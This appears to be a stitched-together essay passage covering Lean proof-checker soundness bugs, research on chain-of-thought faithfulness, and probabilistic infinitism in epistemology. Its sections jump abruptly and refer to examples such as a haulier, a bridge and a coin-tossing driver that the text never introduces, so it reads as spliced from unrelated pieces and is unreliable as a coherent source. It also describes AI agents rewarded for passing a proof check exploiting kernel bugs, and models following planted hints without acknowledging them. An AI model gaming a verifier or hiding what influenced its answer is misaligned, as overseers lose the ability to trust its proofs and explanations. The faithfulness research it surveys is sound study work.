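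The disproof relied on two unrelated bugs, as de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition. Nanoda checked that part but failed to verify a name elsewhere, so an expression in the disproof got past it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the kernel bug to a short proof of False, from which any statement follows. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges that someone could exploit the bug even when using the comparator.

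People found several other faults that summer, often with AI. Patrick Hulin found one in July with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). It didn't affect the comparator. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes three more ways to prove False, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found using the company's internal models.

In one of the three faults, the kernel's answer depended on which comparisons it had already made. The kernel sometimes fails to recognise that two expressions are equal, which is harmless by itself. But it grouped expressions it had found equal, so it might reject a = c when checking it directly, then accept it after confirming a = b and b = c. Selsam's proof exploited this inconsistency. Nanoda rejected that proof but accepted a bogus one based on another of the faults.

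The third fault was in the software underneath the kernel. Lean counts a program's references to each object in memory. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, this 32-bit count could overflow, which corrupted the memory and could lead to a proof of False. The developers also stopped supporting older versions of an arithmetic library because its bugs could produce wrong results. Trusting the kernel therefore also means trusting the programs that manage its memory and do its arithmetic.

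A fault outside the kernel can also mislead someone who looks only at the check marks. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a very short bogus proof with the usual blue marks beside it. The security company used GPT-5.6 to find a bug in a function that cuts up text, then exploited it.

These faults are a weak reason to doubt an ordinary Lean proof. The three that Selsam reported all need deliberately constructed input, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026). The faults matter more when the proof comes from an AI agent that is rewarded for passing the check, since an exploit might be easier for it to find than a proof. But Lean's developers can repair the kernel, and anyone who has the proof files can then recheck them.

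Using two kernels helps only to the extent that they fail in different ways. The Collatz disproof needed two distinct bugs to pass, and de Moura concludes that an independent kernel is still a good safeguard if users keep both kernels up to date. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developers had copied that part of the official design. The comparator can now run nanoda alongside the official kernel, according to Reservoir, Lean's package index.

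Another way to check the checker is to prove that it works. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* is an ongoing effort to do this for a Lean checker within Lean itself, and it has already exposed one bug that could have let false theorems through. Such a proof can't reassure someone who suspects that Lean accepts false statements, because Lean would be checking the proof. Kurt Gödel also proved in 1931 that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Trust in Lean's logic must therefore rest partly on something outside Lean, such as a stronger theory or mathematicians' long experience with similar systems.

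### The statement and what people meant by it

A correct kernel can still certify the wrong theorem, as Naskręcki (2026) warns in *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*. In February 2026, someone pointed the Lean community to a website that credited an AI system with solving an open problem posed by the mathematician Ben Green. Paul Lezeau replied in the Zulip Chat Archive (2026) that the system had proved only a trivial bound already in the literature. The formal statement had been mislabeled as open.

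In another of Rute's examples, a theorem's assumptions contradict one another. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the kernel will accept the theorem whatever its conclusion. A haulier who assumed that the truck weighs both 36 tonnes and 50 tonnes could validly prove that it may cross.

Matching the statement to its meaning would take more work for the classification of finite simple groups. These groups are the basic building blocks of finite systems of symmetries, and the theorem lists them all. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long and has more than 100 authors, Scientific American reports.

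If the whole proof were formalized, the kernel could check that the thousands of pages of argument lead to the formal conclusion, which would be very hard for any one reader to do. People would still have to check that the formal conclusion is the classification theorem. The list contains several infinite families and 26 exceptional groups, and each needs a definition. If someone defined an exceptional group as "any finite simple group that isn't in one of the families", the theorem would be true by definition, and therefore worthless, but the kernel would still accept it.

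Mathematicians also read proofs to understand them. When Claude found a new result in number theory, it recommended that a human number theorist validate its findings. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians studied the work to understand it and how it related to earlier research. Another employee worked with Claude on a Lean version that passed the comparator.

Publication can now come before that kind of understanding. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, describes researchers using Lean as a time-stamp to claim a theorem before they have written an explanation. Until the explanation appears, other mathematicians can cite the kernel's acceptance of the proof as a reason to believe the theorem, but may be unable to say why it is true.

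## Does the answer rest on the reasons stated?

A man believes that his car hasn't been stolen. He has good evidence, since he left it an hour ago in a locked garage with a guard at the door. But he believes it only because he can't bear the thought of losing the car, and he would believe it even if he had left the car unlocked in the street. Lo Guercio (2018), in *Infinitismo y justificación doxástica*, uses a case of this kind to explain basing. Like the driver who relied on a coin toss, the man has propositional justification but not doxastic justification.

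Lo Guercio says that a belief rests on a set of reasons only if the reasons support it and explain why the person holds it. Most accounts of basing treat this explanation as causal, meaning that the reasons either produced the belief or keep it in place. But being a cause isn't enough. If a brain injury makes someone believe that Barcelona is in Spain, the injury explains her belief but isn't her reason for it.

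*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a similar distinction for language models. In faithful reasoning, the prompt affects the trace and the trace affects the answer. But the prompt can also affect the answer directly, and the trace may then be sensible but have no effect, as when the boss's remark that "it's fine" produces the "yes" by itself.

The two routes can also operate together. Suppose the boss's remark and the weights would each have been enough to produce a "yes". If an auditor removes the weights, the answer stays the same, even though it rested partly on them. The philosopher Kevin McCain's account of basing, which Lo Guercio discusses, handles this by considering whether the belief would survive if we kept the reasons and removed its other direct causes. An auditor should therefore also try removing the boss's remark while keeping the weights.

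### Asking for another reason

Lo Guercio uses basing to argue against infinitism. In the example, someone believes Moscow is colder than Bombay but has never considered which city is further north. He often consults a world map at home, so on Klein's definition "Moscow is north of Bombay" is available to him as a reason. But it can't explain why he already believes Moscow is colder. Nobody has infinitely many beliefs, so an endless chain must contain many reasons like this one, and a belief therefore can't rest on the whole chain.

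Infinitists can reply that a belief rests only on the part of the chain that the person has used. Lo Guercio then imagines two people who have given the same reasons for a belief, only one of whom could go on giving reasons forever. Infinitists have to say that the person who could go on has the better justified belief, and Lo Guercio thinks the difference must come from what the belief rests on. That doesn't follow, because facts that neither person has considered could make the difference. If two drivers rely on identical road signs, one accurate and the other out of date, the driver with the accurate sign has the better supported belief, even if neither has considered whether the signs are accurate. Infinitists can say that unused reasons support a belief in the same way, but they then have to accept that a belief rests on only finitely many reasons.

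When a model gives a further reason, such as the yearly inspections of road signs, that reason, too, may support the answer without having helped produce it. Asking more questions won't settle whether it did. To find out what the answer rests on, the auditor has to change something and see whether the answer changes.

### Planting a hint

One way to test whether an answer rests on the stated reasons is to add a hint to the question and see whether the model follows it without saying so. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a suggested answer could sway a model that never mentioned the suggestion in its explanation. In 2025 Chen and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with six types of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint influenced the answer in these tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning traces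 that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it.

Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with published weights, using 498 questions and the same six types of hint. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. When the hint was a user's suggestion, like the boss's remark, the models acknowledged it 53.9% of the time. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the replies. Young suggests that models suppress the information, but a reply leaves out most of the trace anyway. Either way, an auditor who sees only the reply will miss most of the acknowledgements in the trace.

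These percentages depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. If the model writes "the boss says it's fine, but let me check the weights" and then says yes, that may or may not count as admitting that the boss influenced it. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three automatic classifiers to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. On users' suggestions, two of the classifiers agreed barely more often than chance.

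A changed answer doesn't prove that the hint changed it, either. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a different answer on a second try. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) collected 185 problems that Llama-3.1-8B got wrong at first and right after a user suggested the correct answer. The model's traces for these correct answers didn't mention the suggestion. When the researchers asked again with no suggestion, the model solved 59% of the problems. Young reduced this risk by turning off the random choice of words.

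Zaman and Srivastava (2026) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that leaving out the hint does not by itself make a trace unfaithful. Suppose the boss's remark leads the model to read a blurred "30" on the sign as "40". The model writes that the rating is 40 and answers yes because 36 is less than 40. The written steps did produce the answer, although the remark influenced one of them. This is a fair point about faithfulness, but the haulier would still want to know that the boss's remark had influenced the answer.

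The hint test has a more practical problem with newer models, which have largely stopped following the hints. If no answers change, there is nothing for the model to acknowledge. Mayne, Kang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 had begun to ignore such hints reliably, and that Anthropic dropped the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), they instead test whether a model's explanation helps other models predict what it will do when the question changes. If a model says that the truck may cross because 36 is less than 40, a reader should expect it to say no at 46. They measure how much of the remaining error the explanation removes:

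gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics, and every model's explanations helped the predictors. The largest gain was about a third of the predictors' errors removed, which is what happens if, for example, their accuracy rises from 70% to 80%. Explanations from a different model that had given the same answer helped less, so the gain doesn't come only from reading a plausible explanation.

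Some explanations were still misleading. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 explained that it would not actively cause harm, then chose to cause harm when the researchers swapped the genders of the people involved. Mayne and colleagues also say that they are testing whether an explanation describes the model's reasoning, regardless of whether the explanation helped cause the answer. A high gain is therefore useful for predicting the model, but it doesn't show that the model reached its answer through the trace.

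### Cutting and editing the trace

An auditor can test that more directly by altering the trace. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) paraphrased traces or added mistakes to them, then looked at the model's answers. The answers depended heavily on the trace in some tasks and hardly at all in others. On most tasks, larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning. *CASE* (2026) describes two simple versions of this kind of test. In the filler test, the auditor replaces the whole trace with dots and counts how often the answer changes. In the early-answering test, the auditor cuts the trace off after each sentence and asks for an answer immediately.

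In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) used early answering to find where a model settles on its answer. They tested three models on mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science. They cut off the reasoning after each sentence, made the model answer, and recorded its confidence. Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the next largest. Google's gemma-4-26B-A4B often reached the boundary after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%.

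Models often went on to express doubts and recheck their work, but these later steps rarely affected the answer. Scalena and colleagues therefore call them epiphenomenal, meaning they accompany the answer without helping to produce it.

This may be too strong. If someone adds up a bill, checks the sum and finds it correct, the check doesn't change her answer, but she would have changed it if the check had failed. Cutting the trace can't distinguish a successful check from an empty one. Scalena and colleagues also altered some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME problems, which is a better test:

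| Share of numbers altered | Answer unchanged, numbers altered up to the boundary | Answer unchanged, numbers altered after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Altering the earlier numbers did far more damage. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the researchers left out the rest of the trace when they altered the earlier part, so the model had no later steps to help it recover. When they altered half of the later numbers, 28% of the answers changed, so that text did have some influence. Still, stopping the models near the boundary shortened the trace by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy. If the later checks had often caught mistakes, stopping early should have reduced accuracy more.

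They included only traces where the reasoning helped, leaving out questions that the model could answer correctly without a trace. An auditor can therefore use their results to learn which part of a useful trace matters, but not how often traces are useful.

### Reading the answer before the trace begins

A researcher with a model's weights can look for the answer before the model has written any reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, gave yes/no questions to five small models from 2024. They recorded each model's internal activity at the colon in "Let's think step by step:" and trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the eventual answer from it. They scored the probe by how often it would rank a randomly chosen "yes" case above a "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The results for Gemma 2 9B follow a clear pattern:

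| Task | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Judging whether sports claims are plausible | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The probe did worst on logical deduction, the task where the trace helped most. The model seems to have worked out many of its answers there while writing, whereas it could nearly always have answered the anachronism questions straight away.

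Researchers may be able to predict a model's answer before it is fixed, just as a good teacher can often tell which pupils will get a sum right before they do it. Cox and colleagues therefore also shifted the model's internal activity towards the opposite answer. This often changed the answer, and was more effective than equally large shifts in unrelated directions. In one case, a model that had correctly identified Lionel Messi as a footballer wrote after the shift that he was a basketball player and drew the wrong conclusion. In other cases, the model stated true premises but gave an answer that didn't follow from them.

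This shows that the activity the probe detects can influence the answer. But Cox and colleagues altered that activity at every token while the model wrote its trace. The Messi answer could have changed because the model wrote a false premise and then reasoned from it, in which case the answer did rest on the trace. The cases where the conclusion didn't follow from the trace are better evidence that the activity influenced the answer directly.

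The filler test, which replaces the trace with dots, changed the answer at most 20% of the time in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. This suggests that most answers didn't need the trace. But Gemma 2 9B changed 52% of a sample of its correct answers about sports, even though it was right 77.8% of the time on that task when asked to answer directly. The dots may have disrupted the model in a way that having no trace did not. An edit to the trace may therefore change an answer even if the answer didn't depend on the stated reasons.

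### When a model has to write things down

There is a good argument that some answers must depend on the trace. A language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. If a problem needs a longer series of dependent steps than those layers can carry out, the model has to write down some intermediate results and read them back. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) makes this precise by defining a model's opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation it can do without producing an intermediate step that people can interpret. The paper calculates upper limits on this depth for Google's Gemma 3 models.

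*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives an upper limit of 21,235 for the newer Gemma 4 26B A4B. DiffusionGemma, a related model that refines a block of text over many rounds, has a limit of 608,016 if people can't interpret what passes between rounds, and 23,571 if they can. DiffusionGemma could therefore have room for 28.6 or 1.1 times as much hidden computation as Gemma 4, depending on whether we count what passes between rounds as readable.

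*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) proposes a rule for deciding, before training begins, whether a model's text counts as readable. Roughly, it does if the model first learned to produce natural language where the text appears and its developers haven't used the text merely to encode hidden activity. Ordinary later training, including reinforcement learning, doesn't change this. The rule is easy to apply, but it would still count text as readable if the model gradually learned to give ordinary words private meanings.

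These limits are also far too high to show whether a model needed its trace to add 12 and 24. They show that a long enough computation must pass through text. There is also direct evidence for harder questions. Scalena and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b often held a confident answer before the boundary and then revised it. Traces with such revisions were more than twice as long as the others. A trace is therefore more likely to have helped produce the answer on a hard problem than on an easy one.

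A trace may not mean what it appears to mean, even if the model needs it. Puduppully and colleagues' small models benefited from partly scrambled traces that their checker rejected entirely. The argument from serial depth shows that the model must use some text to carry information forward, but an auditor also wants to know whether the model relied on the reasons a reader would find in that text.

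### An argument that models never base their answers on reasons

In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) argues that the outputs of language models systematically lack proper basing. The argument draws on two experiments in which a model repeatedly chose a change to a system, explained why it should help, and then saw the result. In one, the model tried to make programs run faster, and in the other, it adjusted the settings used to train a neural network.

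| Task | Actions that improved the result | Explanations that matched the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up programs | 72% | 41% |
| Adjusting training settings | 60% | 90% |

On one program, the model recommended a change that would supposedly reduce cache misses, which occur when the processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program ran slightly faster, but the cache miss rate stayed at about 22.2%. In the training task, the model correctly diagnosed unstable training and chose a remedy, but the network's error on held-out data rose from 0.77 to 1.17. Chacón Sartori concludes that correct explanations neither produced the successful actions nor led to success when the model gave them. The paper compares this to a student who gives the right answer but ignores the teacher's sound explanation, and so doesn't know that the answer is right.

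The experiments don't support this conclusion about basing, because neither percentage measures basing. A driver who avoids a bridge because she wrongly believes it is closed has still based her decision on that belief, even if she happens to avoid a traffic jam. A doctor can base a treatment on a correct diagnosis and still see it fail. Chacón Sartori tells us that the student ignored the explanation, but nobody checked whether the model ignored its own.

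Chacón Sartori could reply that proper basing requires a correct explanation that leads to a successful action, so an action with a false explanation is never properly based. But if the two rates for the training task, 90% and 60%, cover the same attempts, then at least half of those attempts (90% + 60% − 100%) had both a correct explanation and a successful action. A researcher could test whether the explanation produced the action in those cases by replacing "the training is unstable" with a different diagnosis and seeing whether the model chooses a different remedy.

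The experiments show that an auditor can't infer a correct explanation from a good result, or the reverse. Chacón Sartori acknowledges that two tasks can't establish how common the pattern is.

### Testing the tests

If basing needs a causal test, the auditor has to check whether the test works. This is harder than checking a proof verifier, because there is usually no record of what produced an answer. Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026), in *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, avoided this problem by designing tasks whose output reveals the computation that must have produced it. An auditor could do something similar with the bridge by having the boss misstate the total weight as 35 tonnes. If the model writes "12 + 24 = 35", it almost certainly took the total from the boss.

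Gur-Arieh and colleagues built a set of 3,066 labelled traces from 13 tasks and ten models to test the leading measures of faithfulness. Most did little better than chance, and they did worse on longer traces. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best measure scored 0.70 at judging whole traces, and a different one scored 0.59 at judging individual steps. Neither did well at the other task, and both needed a lot of computation. An auditor who relied on one of these scores to accept or reject a single trace would often be wrong.

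A test can even give misleading results. Angdembay and colleagues examined a measure that deletes each reasoning step in turn and records how much the model's confidence in its answer changes. A large change is supposed to indicate a faithful trace. The measure scored 0.349 against human labels from the FaithCoT-Bench collection, so reversing its verdicts would have made it more accurate.

They suggest a plausible reason. A model that can solve the bridge problem can redo 12 + 24 after an auditor deletes the total, so its answer survives. A model that has built an argument around a suggested answer may not reach that answer if a step is missing. The measure then gives the competent model the lower score. Deleting steps shows how much the answer depends on that particular text, not whether the text describes how the model reached the answer.

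The human labels are doubtful. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) questions whether people can judge faithfulness at all, since they can't see how billions of internal values interact. Between two versions of FaithCoT-Bench, the number of correct answers with traces labelled unfaithful fell from 185 to 107, although the total number of labelled traces rose. The annotators may also have been quicker to call a trace unfaithful when they knew the answer was wrong. GPT-4o-mini, which judged the traces without being told the right answers, matched the labels better than any of the automatic measures, scoring 0.782, but that may only mean that it and the annotators find the same traces suspicious.

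Angdembay and colleagues got the same reversed result on their traces from planted hints, without using human labels. They admit that this is weaker confirmation than it looks, because they chose the genuine traces from problems the model could already solve, where deleting a step should matter least.

Different tests also measure different things. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes training models to do better on one test and then checking their results on others. Gains on one test that alters the prompt or trace often did not carry over to other tests of that kind. Training models to do better on tests that alter their stored knowledge gave more consistent gains. A claim that a model is "80% faithful" therefore means little without the name of the test.

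The auditor can still learn from trying a test on cases where the cause of the answer is known, but those cases have to resemble the ones the auditor wants to judge. Angdembay and colleagues told seven models to write convincing arguments for answers they had been given, and trained probes to distinguish these arguments from genuine solutions. The probes worked to some extent on all seven models. When the researchers tried such probes on the human-labelled traces from two of the models, they found no reliable sign that the probes could identify the unfaithful traces.

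## How far back must an audit go if each reason is only probable?

The haulier may be fairly confident that the sign is right, less confident about the inspection behind it, and know almost nothing about the laboratory that tested the steel. Such doubts may seem to accumulate, so that a long chain of merely probable reasons gives its conclusion hardly any support.

The American philosopher C. I. Lewis argued in 1929 that a claim can be probable only if something else is certain. If a claim is probable only given a reason, and that reason is probable only given another, he thought we had to multiply the probabilities. Each is less than 1, so he expected the product of an endless series to be zero. Bertrand Russell made the same argument in 1948. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach wrote to him about a mistake in it, and Russell admitted the mistake about three weeks later. Lewis kept his view,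 and in 1952 he wrote that he doubted anyone could prove that an endless chain of this kind leads to a number other than zero.

Reichenbach died the following year without answering. *Fading Foundations* (Atkinson and Peijnenburg, 2017) contains the proof. An auditor can also use the result to work out how many reasons to ask for.

### Cases where the reason is false

Lewis had overlooked that a claim can be true even when the reason for it is false. Let q be "the bridge can carry 40 tonnes" and let A₁ be "the engineer's report is accurate". Let α be the probability of q if A₁ is true, and β the probability of q if A₁ is false. The law of total probability, a basic theorem, then gives:

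P(q) = α × P(A₁) + β × (1 − P(A₁))

Lewis kept only the first term. Suppose that α is 0.95, because even an accurate report can miss a hidden crack, and that β is 0.45, because a careless report may still be right about the 40 tonnes. If the report has a 0.8 chance of being accurate, Lewis's method gives 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. The correct figure is 0.76 + 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.85. (The proof score that Tafjord and colleagues use in *Entailer* also leaves out the second term, so it is at best a lower limit on a claim's probability.)

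Atkinson and Peijnenburg write γ for α − β, which measures how much difference the reason makes. The formula then becomes:

P(q) = β + γP(A₁)

The engineer relied on strength tests, so A₁ has a reason of its own, A₂, "the strength tests were sound". The same law gives P(A₁) = β₁ + γ₁P(A₂). If we number the first link 0 and substitute this into the formula for q, we get P(q) = β₀ + γ₀β₁ + γ₀γ₁P(A₂). Continuing in this way as far as some last reason, Aₘ₊₁, gives:

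P(q) = β₀ + γ₀β₁ + γ₀γ₁β₂ + … + γ₀γ₁…γₘ₋₁βₘ + γ₀γ₁…γₘP(Aₘ₊₁)

Only the final term contains the probability of the ground. The earlier terms depend on how strongly each claim is linked to its reason. Atkinson and Peijnenburg assume that every reason makes its claim more probable, so every γ is above 0. Unless a claim and its reason must be true or false together, γ is also below 1. Multiplying by another γ then makes the final term smaller, so the ground usually matters less as the chain grows, an effect they call "fading foundations".

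In most endless chains the final term vanishes and the other terms add up to a definite number. If α and β are the same at every link, that number is β/(1 − γ). With α = 0.95 and β = 0.45, it is 0.45/0.5, or 0.9, so an endless chain doesn't have to drive the probability to zero.

### When the rest of the chain stops mattering

An auditor who has traced a few reasons usually won't know how probable the last one is, but its probability must lie between 0 and 1. Setting it to 0 in the formula gives the lowest possible value of P(q), and setting it to 1 gives the highest. The difference between the two is the product of the γs.

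Adding a reason can't widen the interval. If the product of the γs so far is G and the new link has values α and β, the lowest value rises by G × β and the highest falls by G × (1 − α). So the auditor can choose an acceptable width in advance, multiply the γs one by one, and stop when the product drops below that width. The auditor doesn't need to know how probable the ground is, or even whether the chain has an end.

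Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017), in *Finite Minds*, a chapter of the same book, compare two sets of numbers. In what we can call the loose chain, α is 0.95 and β is 0.45 at every link, so γ is 0.5. In the tight chain, α is 0.99 and β is 0.04, so γ is 0.95. The table gives the lowest and highest values of P(q), with some rows added from the formula:

| Links | Loose chain | Tight chain |
|---|---|---|
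| 1 | 0.450 to 0.950 | 0.040 to 0.990 |
| 2 | 0.675 to 0.925 | 0.078 to 0.981 |
| 3 | 0.788 to 0.913 | 0.114 to 0.971 |
| 7 | 0.893 to 0.901 | 0.241 to 0.940 |
| 26 | 0.900 | 0.589 to 0.853 |
| 90 | 0.900 | 0.792 to 0.802 |
| Endless | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The interval's width falls below 0.01 after seven links in the loose chain, since 0.5⁷ is about 0.008, and after 90 in the tight one. An auditor who wants a single figure can do slightly better by taking the middle of the interval, as Peijnenburg and Atkinson recommend in *Finite Minds and Open Minds* (2019). If P(q) lies between 0.65 and 0.67, an estimate of 0.66 is wrong by at most 0.01. Getting within 0.01 this way takes six links in the loose chain and 77 in the tight one.

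They describe justification as a trade-off between precision and the number of reasons a person can handle. Someone who can handle only three reasons has to accept a wider interval. The acceptable width depends on what the answer is for, and the formula can't determine it.

Peijnenburg and Atkinson also say that the decision to stop does not depend on whether a reason is obvious or highly probable. On their reading, Klein and the philosopher Nicholas Rescher would stop at a reason that is obvious enough in context. Peijnenburg and Atkinson would stop when any further reason, however doubtful, could make only a negligible difference to the claim.

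This seems right if the auditor has no idea how probable the last reason is, but auditors often have some idea. If the auditor can establish that its probability lies between 0.9 and 1, the interval for q becomes ten times narrower. In the tight chain, establishing the first reason's probability to within 0.01 narrows the interval as much as tracing ninety links. An auditor therefore has good grounds for stopping at a reason that is easy to check, provided somebody checks it.

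### Why near-deductive chains need the longest audits

The tight chain needs so many more links, even though its reasons look better, because each link passes on nearly all the uncertainty about the ground. γ is close to 1 only when a claim is almost certainly true if its reason is true and almost certainly false if its reason is false. With looser links, the claim can more easily be true or false for other reasons, so the ground matters less.

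The links in a calculation are usually tight. Suppose a mathematical trace has 20 steps, each of which uses the result of the one before. Let α be 0.999, because the model rarely makes a mistake, and let β be 0.001, because a wrong intermediate result hardly ever leads to a right one. Then γ is 0.998. If the auditor knows nothing about the starting figure, the probability that the answer is right could be anywhere between 0.02 and 0.98 after 20 links. It would take 2,301 links to narrow that range to less than 0.01, far more than the trace has. But if the auditor compares the starting figure with the problem and finds it correct, that one check puts the probability at 0.98.

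Most audits involve both kinds of link. In the bridge trace, the step from the load to the total is tight, because if the load isn't 24 tonnes, the total is almost certainly not 36. The step from the total to "the truck is under 40 tonnes" is looser, because a total of 35 or 37 would also be under 40. The chain behind the rating, through the engineer's report and the strength tests, is probably looser still. So if the load might be wrong by ten tonnes, the haulier can't expect that doubt to fade much and should send the truck to a weighbridge. For the rating, a few questions about its history may be enough.

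A single very loose link anywhere in the chain can shorten an audit considerably. If one γ is 0.01, the width can't exceed 0.01, even if all the others are 0.99. This is only because the reason at that link makes almost no difference to its claim, so the reasons behind it can't make much difference either.

If γ is 1 at every link, the ground's influence never fades. This happens when α is 1 and β is 0, so that each claim is true if and only if its reason is. All the claims in the chain then have the same probability, and adding links does not determine that probability. Dancy complains that endless chains show only that one claim is justified if another is, and in this case he is right. Atkinson and Peijnenburg argue that his complaint fails for most probabilistic chains, because the αs and βs together determine how probable the claim is. They also think this gives a precise meaning to Klein's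 idea that justification emerges from a whole series of reasons, since no single member of the chain supplies the final probability.

In one-way entailment, a reason guarantees its claim, but the claim could be true without it, so α is 1 and β is, say, 0.2. In a finite chain, the ground's influence then fades. After ten links P(q) is at least 0.89 whatever the ground's probability, because each claim has a chance of being true even if its reason is false, and a true claim guarantees all those it supports. But in an endless chain with these numbers, every claim would have probability 1, leaving no cases of a false reason for β to describe. Atkinson and Peijnenburg show that in an endless chain of entailments, β must shrink so quickly from link to link that the ground keeps its influence. Turri's clock series illustrates this, since no amount of halving removes the doubt about whether Fran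 misread the time.

Even without strict entailment, the ground can keep its influence if, roughly, both 1 − α and β shrink faster than 1/n, where n is the link's number. In one of Atkinson and Peijnenburg's examples, γ is 1 − 1/(n + 2)², so it starts at 3/4 and rises to 8/9 and then 15/16. The product of these numbers falls towards a limit of 1/2, so an auditor who questioned this chain forever would still be left with an interval of width 1/2.

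### A precise answer can be a low one

The width of the interval measures how precisely the chain determines P(q), not how high P(q) is. If α is 0.6 and β is 0.1, then γ is 0.5, as in the loose chain, and seven links are again enough. But P(q) now lies between 0.198 and 0.206, with a limit of 0.2, so the truck should stay where it is even though the audit is just as precise.

An auditor who only needs to know whether P(q) is high enough can often stop sooner. Suppose the haulier wants a probability of at least 0.75. In the loose chain, three links are enough to confirm it, because P(q) must then be at least 0.788. With 0.6 and 0.1, one link is enough to rule it out, because P(q) can't be higher than 0.6.

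A longer chain can make the claim less probable. If the ground of the tight chain has a probability of 0.95, P(q) is 0.935 with two links, 0.885 with 11 and 0.840 with 26, and it keeps falling towards 0.8. An auditor who required 0.85 would accept the claim after 11 links and reject it after 26. Atkinson and Peijnenburg therefore qualify Klein and Fantl's view that longer series give more justification. Adding reasons brings P(q) closer to its final value, which may be lower than its earlier value.

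They also think that justification requires an increase in probability, but that such an increase is not sufficient. In *Infinitism and probabilistic justification*, Bewersdorf (2014) considers their claim that an endless chain can justify a belief and asks how far each of three probabilistic definitions of justification supports it.

Lewis's multiplication gives the probability that every step in a chain is true, which is different from the probability that the final claim is true. If a trace has 100 steps and each has an independent 0.99 chance of being right, the chance that they are all right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. In a tight chain of 100 links whose ground is certainly true, the final claim has a probability of about 0.80. If each claim depends only on the reason directly behind it, the chance that the whole chain is true is again about 0.37. There is therefore a chance of about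 0.44 that the final claim is true but something earlier in the chain is false.

Puduppully and colleagues found many such cases, in which their small models reached correct answers through invalid traces. Someone who wants to publish the reasoning as a proof should use the 0.37, and the haulier, who only wants to know whether the bridge will hold, the 0.80.

### Is calculating the same as giving reasons?

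Jeremy Gwiazda objected in 2010 that computing the limit of an endless chain isn't the same as completing the chain. We can quickly calculate that the loose chain leads to 0.9, but doing so doesn't give infinitely many reasons. In a later paper, *A Proof of the Impossibility of Completing Infinitely Many Tasks*, he argues that nobody could give infinitely many reasons one at a time. To finish, a person must first have exactly one task left, and someone with infinitely many tasks never reaches that point.

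Rescher makes a related distinction between passing a point on a road and making a journey. You must pass the halfway point to reach a destination, and this is harmless even though there is always another halfway point before it. But if every journey first required a separate journey to the halfway point, nobody could go anywhere, because each journey takes planning and intention. Giving a reason seems more like making a journey than passing a point.

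Atkinson and Peijnenburg accept that calculating and giving reasons are different abilities, but think justification draws on both. People who give probable reasons are to some extent subject to the rules of probability, just as those who give deductive reasons are subject to the rules of logic. Their stopping rule also doesn't require anyone to compute a limit. In the loose chain, the auditor hears seven reasons and multiplies seven numbers.

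This reply is a good defence of the stopping rule, which involves only finitely many reasons. It gives less support to their claim that endless chains "can be completed". They have proved that most such chains give the claim being justified a definite probability, and Gwiazda can accept this while denying that anyone has completed the series of reasons.

Podlaskowski and Smith make the same point with a character called Carl, who is brilliant at calculating probabilities but can't grasp certain concepts. Carl has an endless list of reasons and an endless list of conditional probabilities. The lists correspond perfectly, but he doesn't know this, and some of the reasons use concepts he can't grasp. He can still calculate the probability of the first claim. Podlaskowski and Smith say the calculation obviously doesn't justify him in believing the claim, because reasons he can't understand can't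 justify his belief.

Atkinson and Peijnenburg agree about Carl. They meant that justification involves some calculation, not that calculation is enough, and the calculation may occur only in a philosopher's reconstruction of what people do. They add that a person often needs only a few reasons available, because the rest of the chain would make so little difference.

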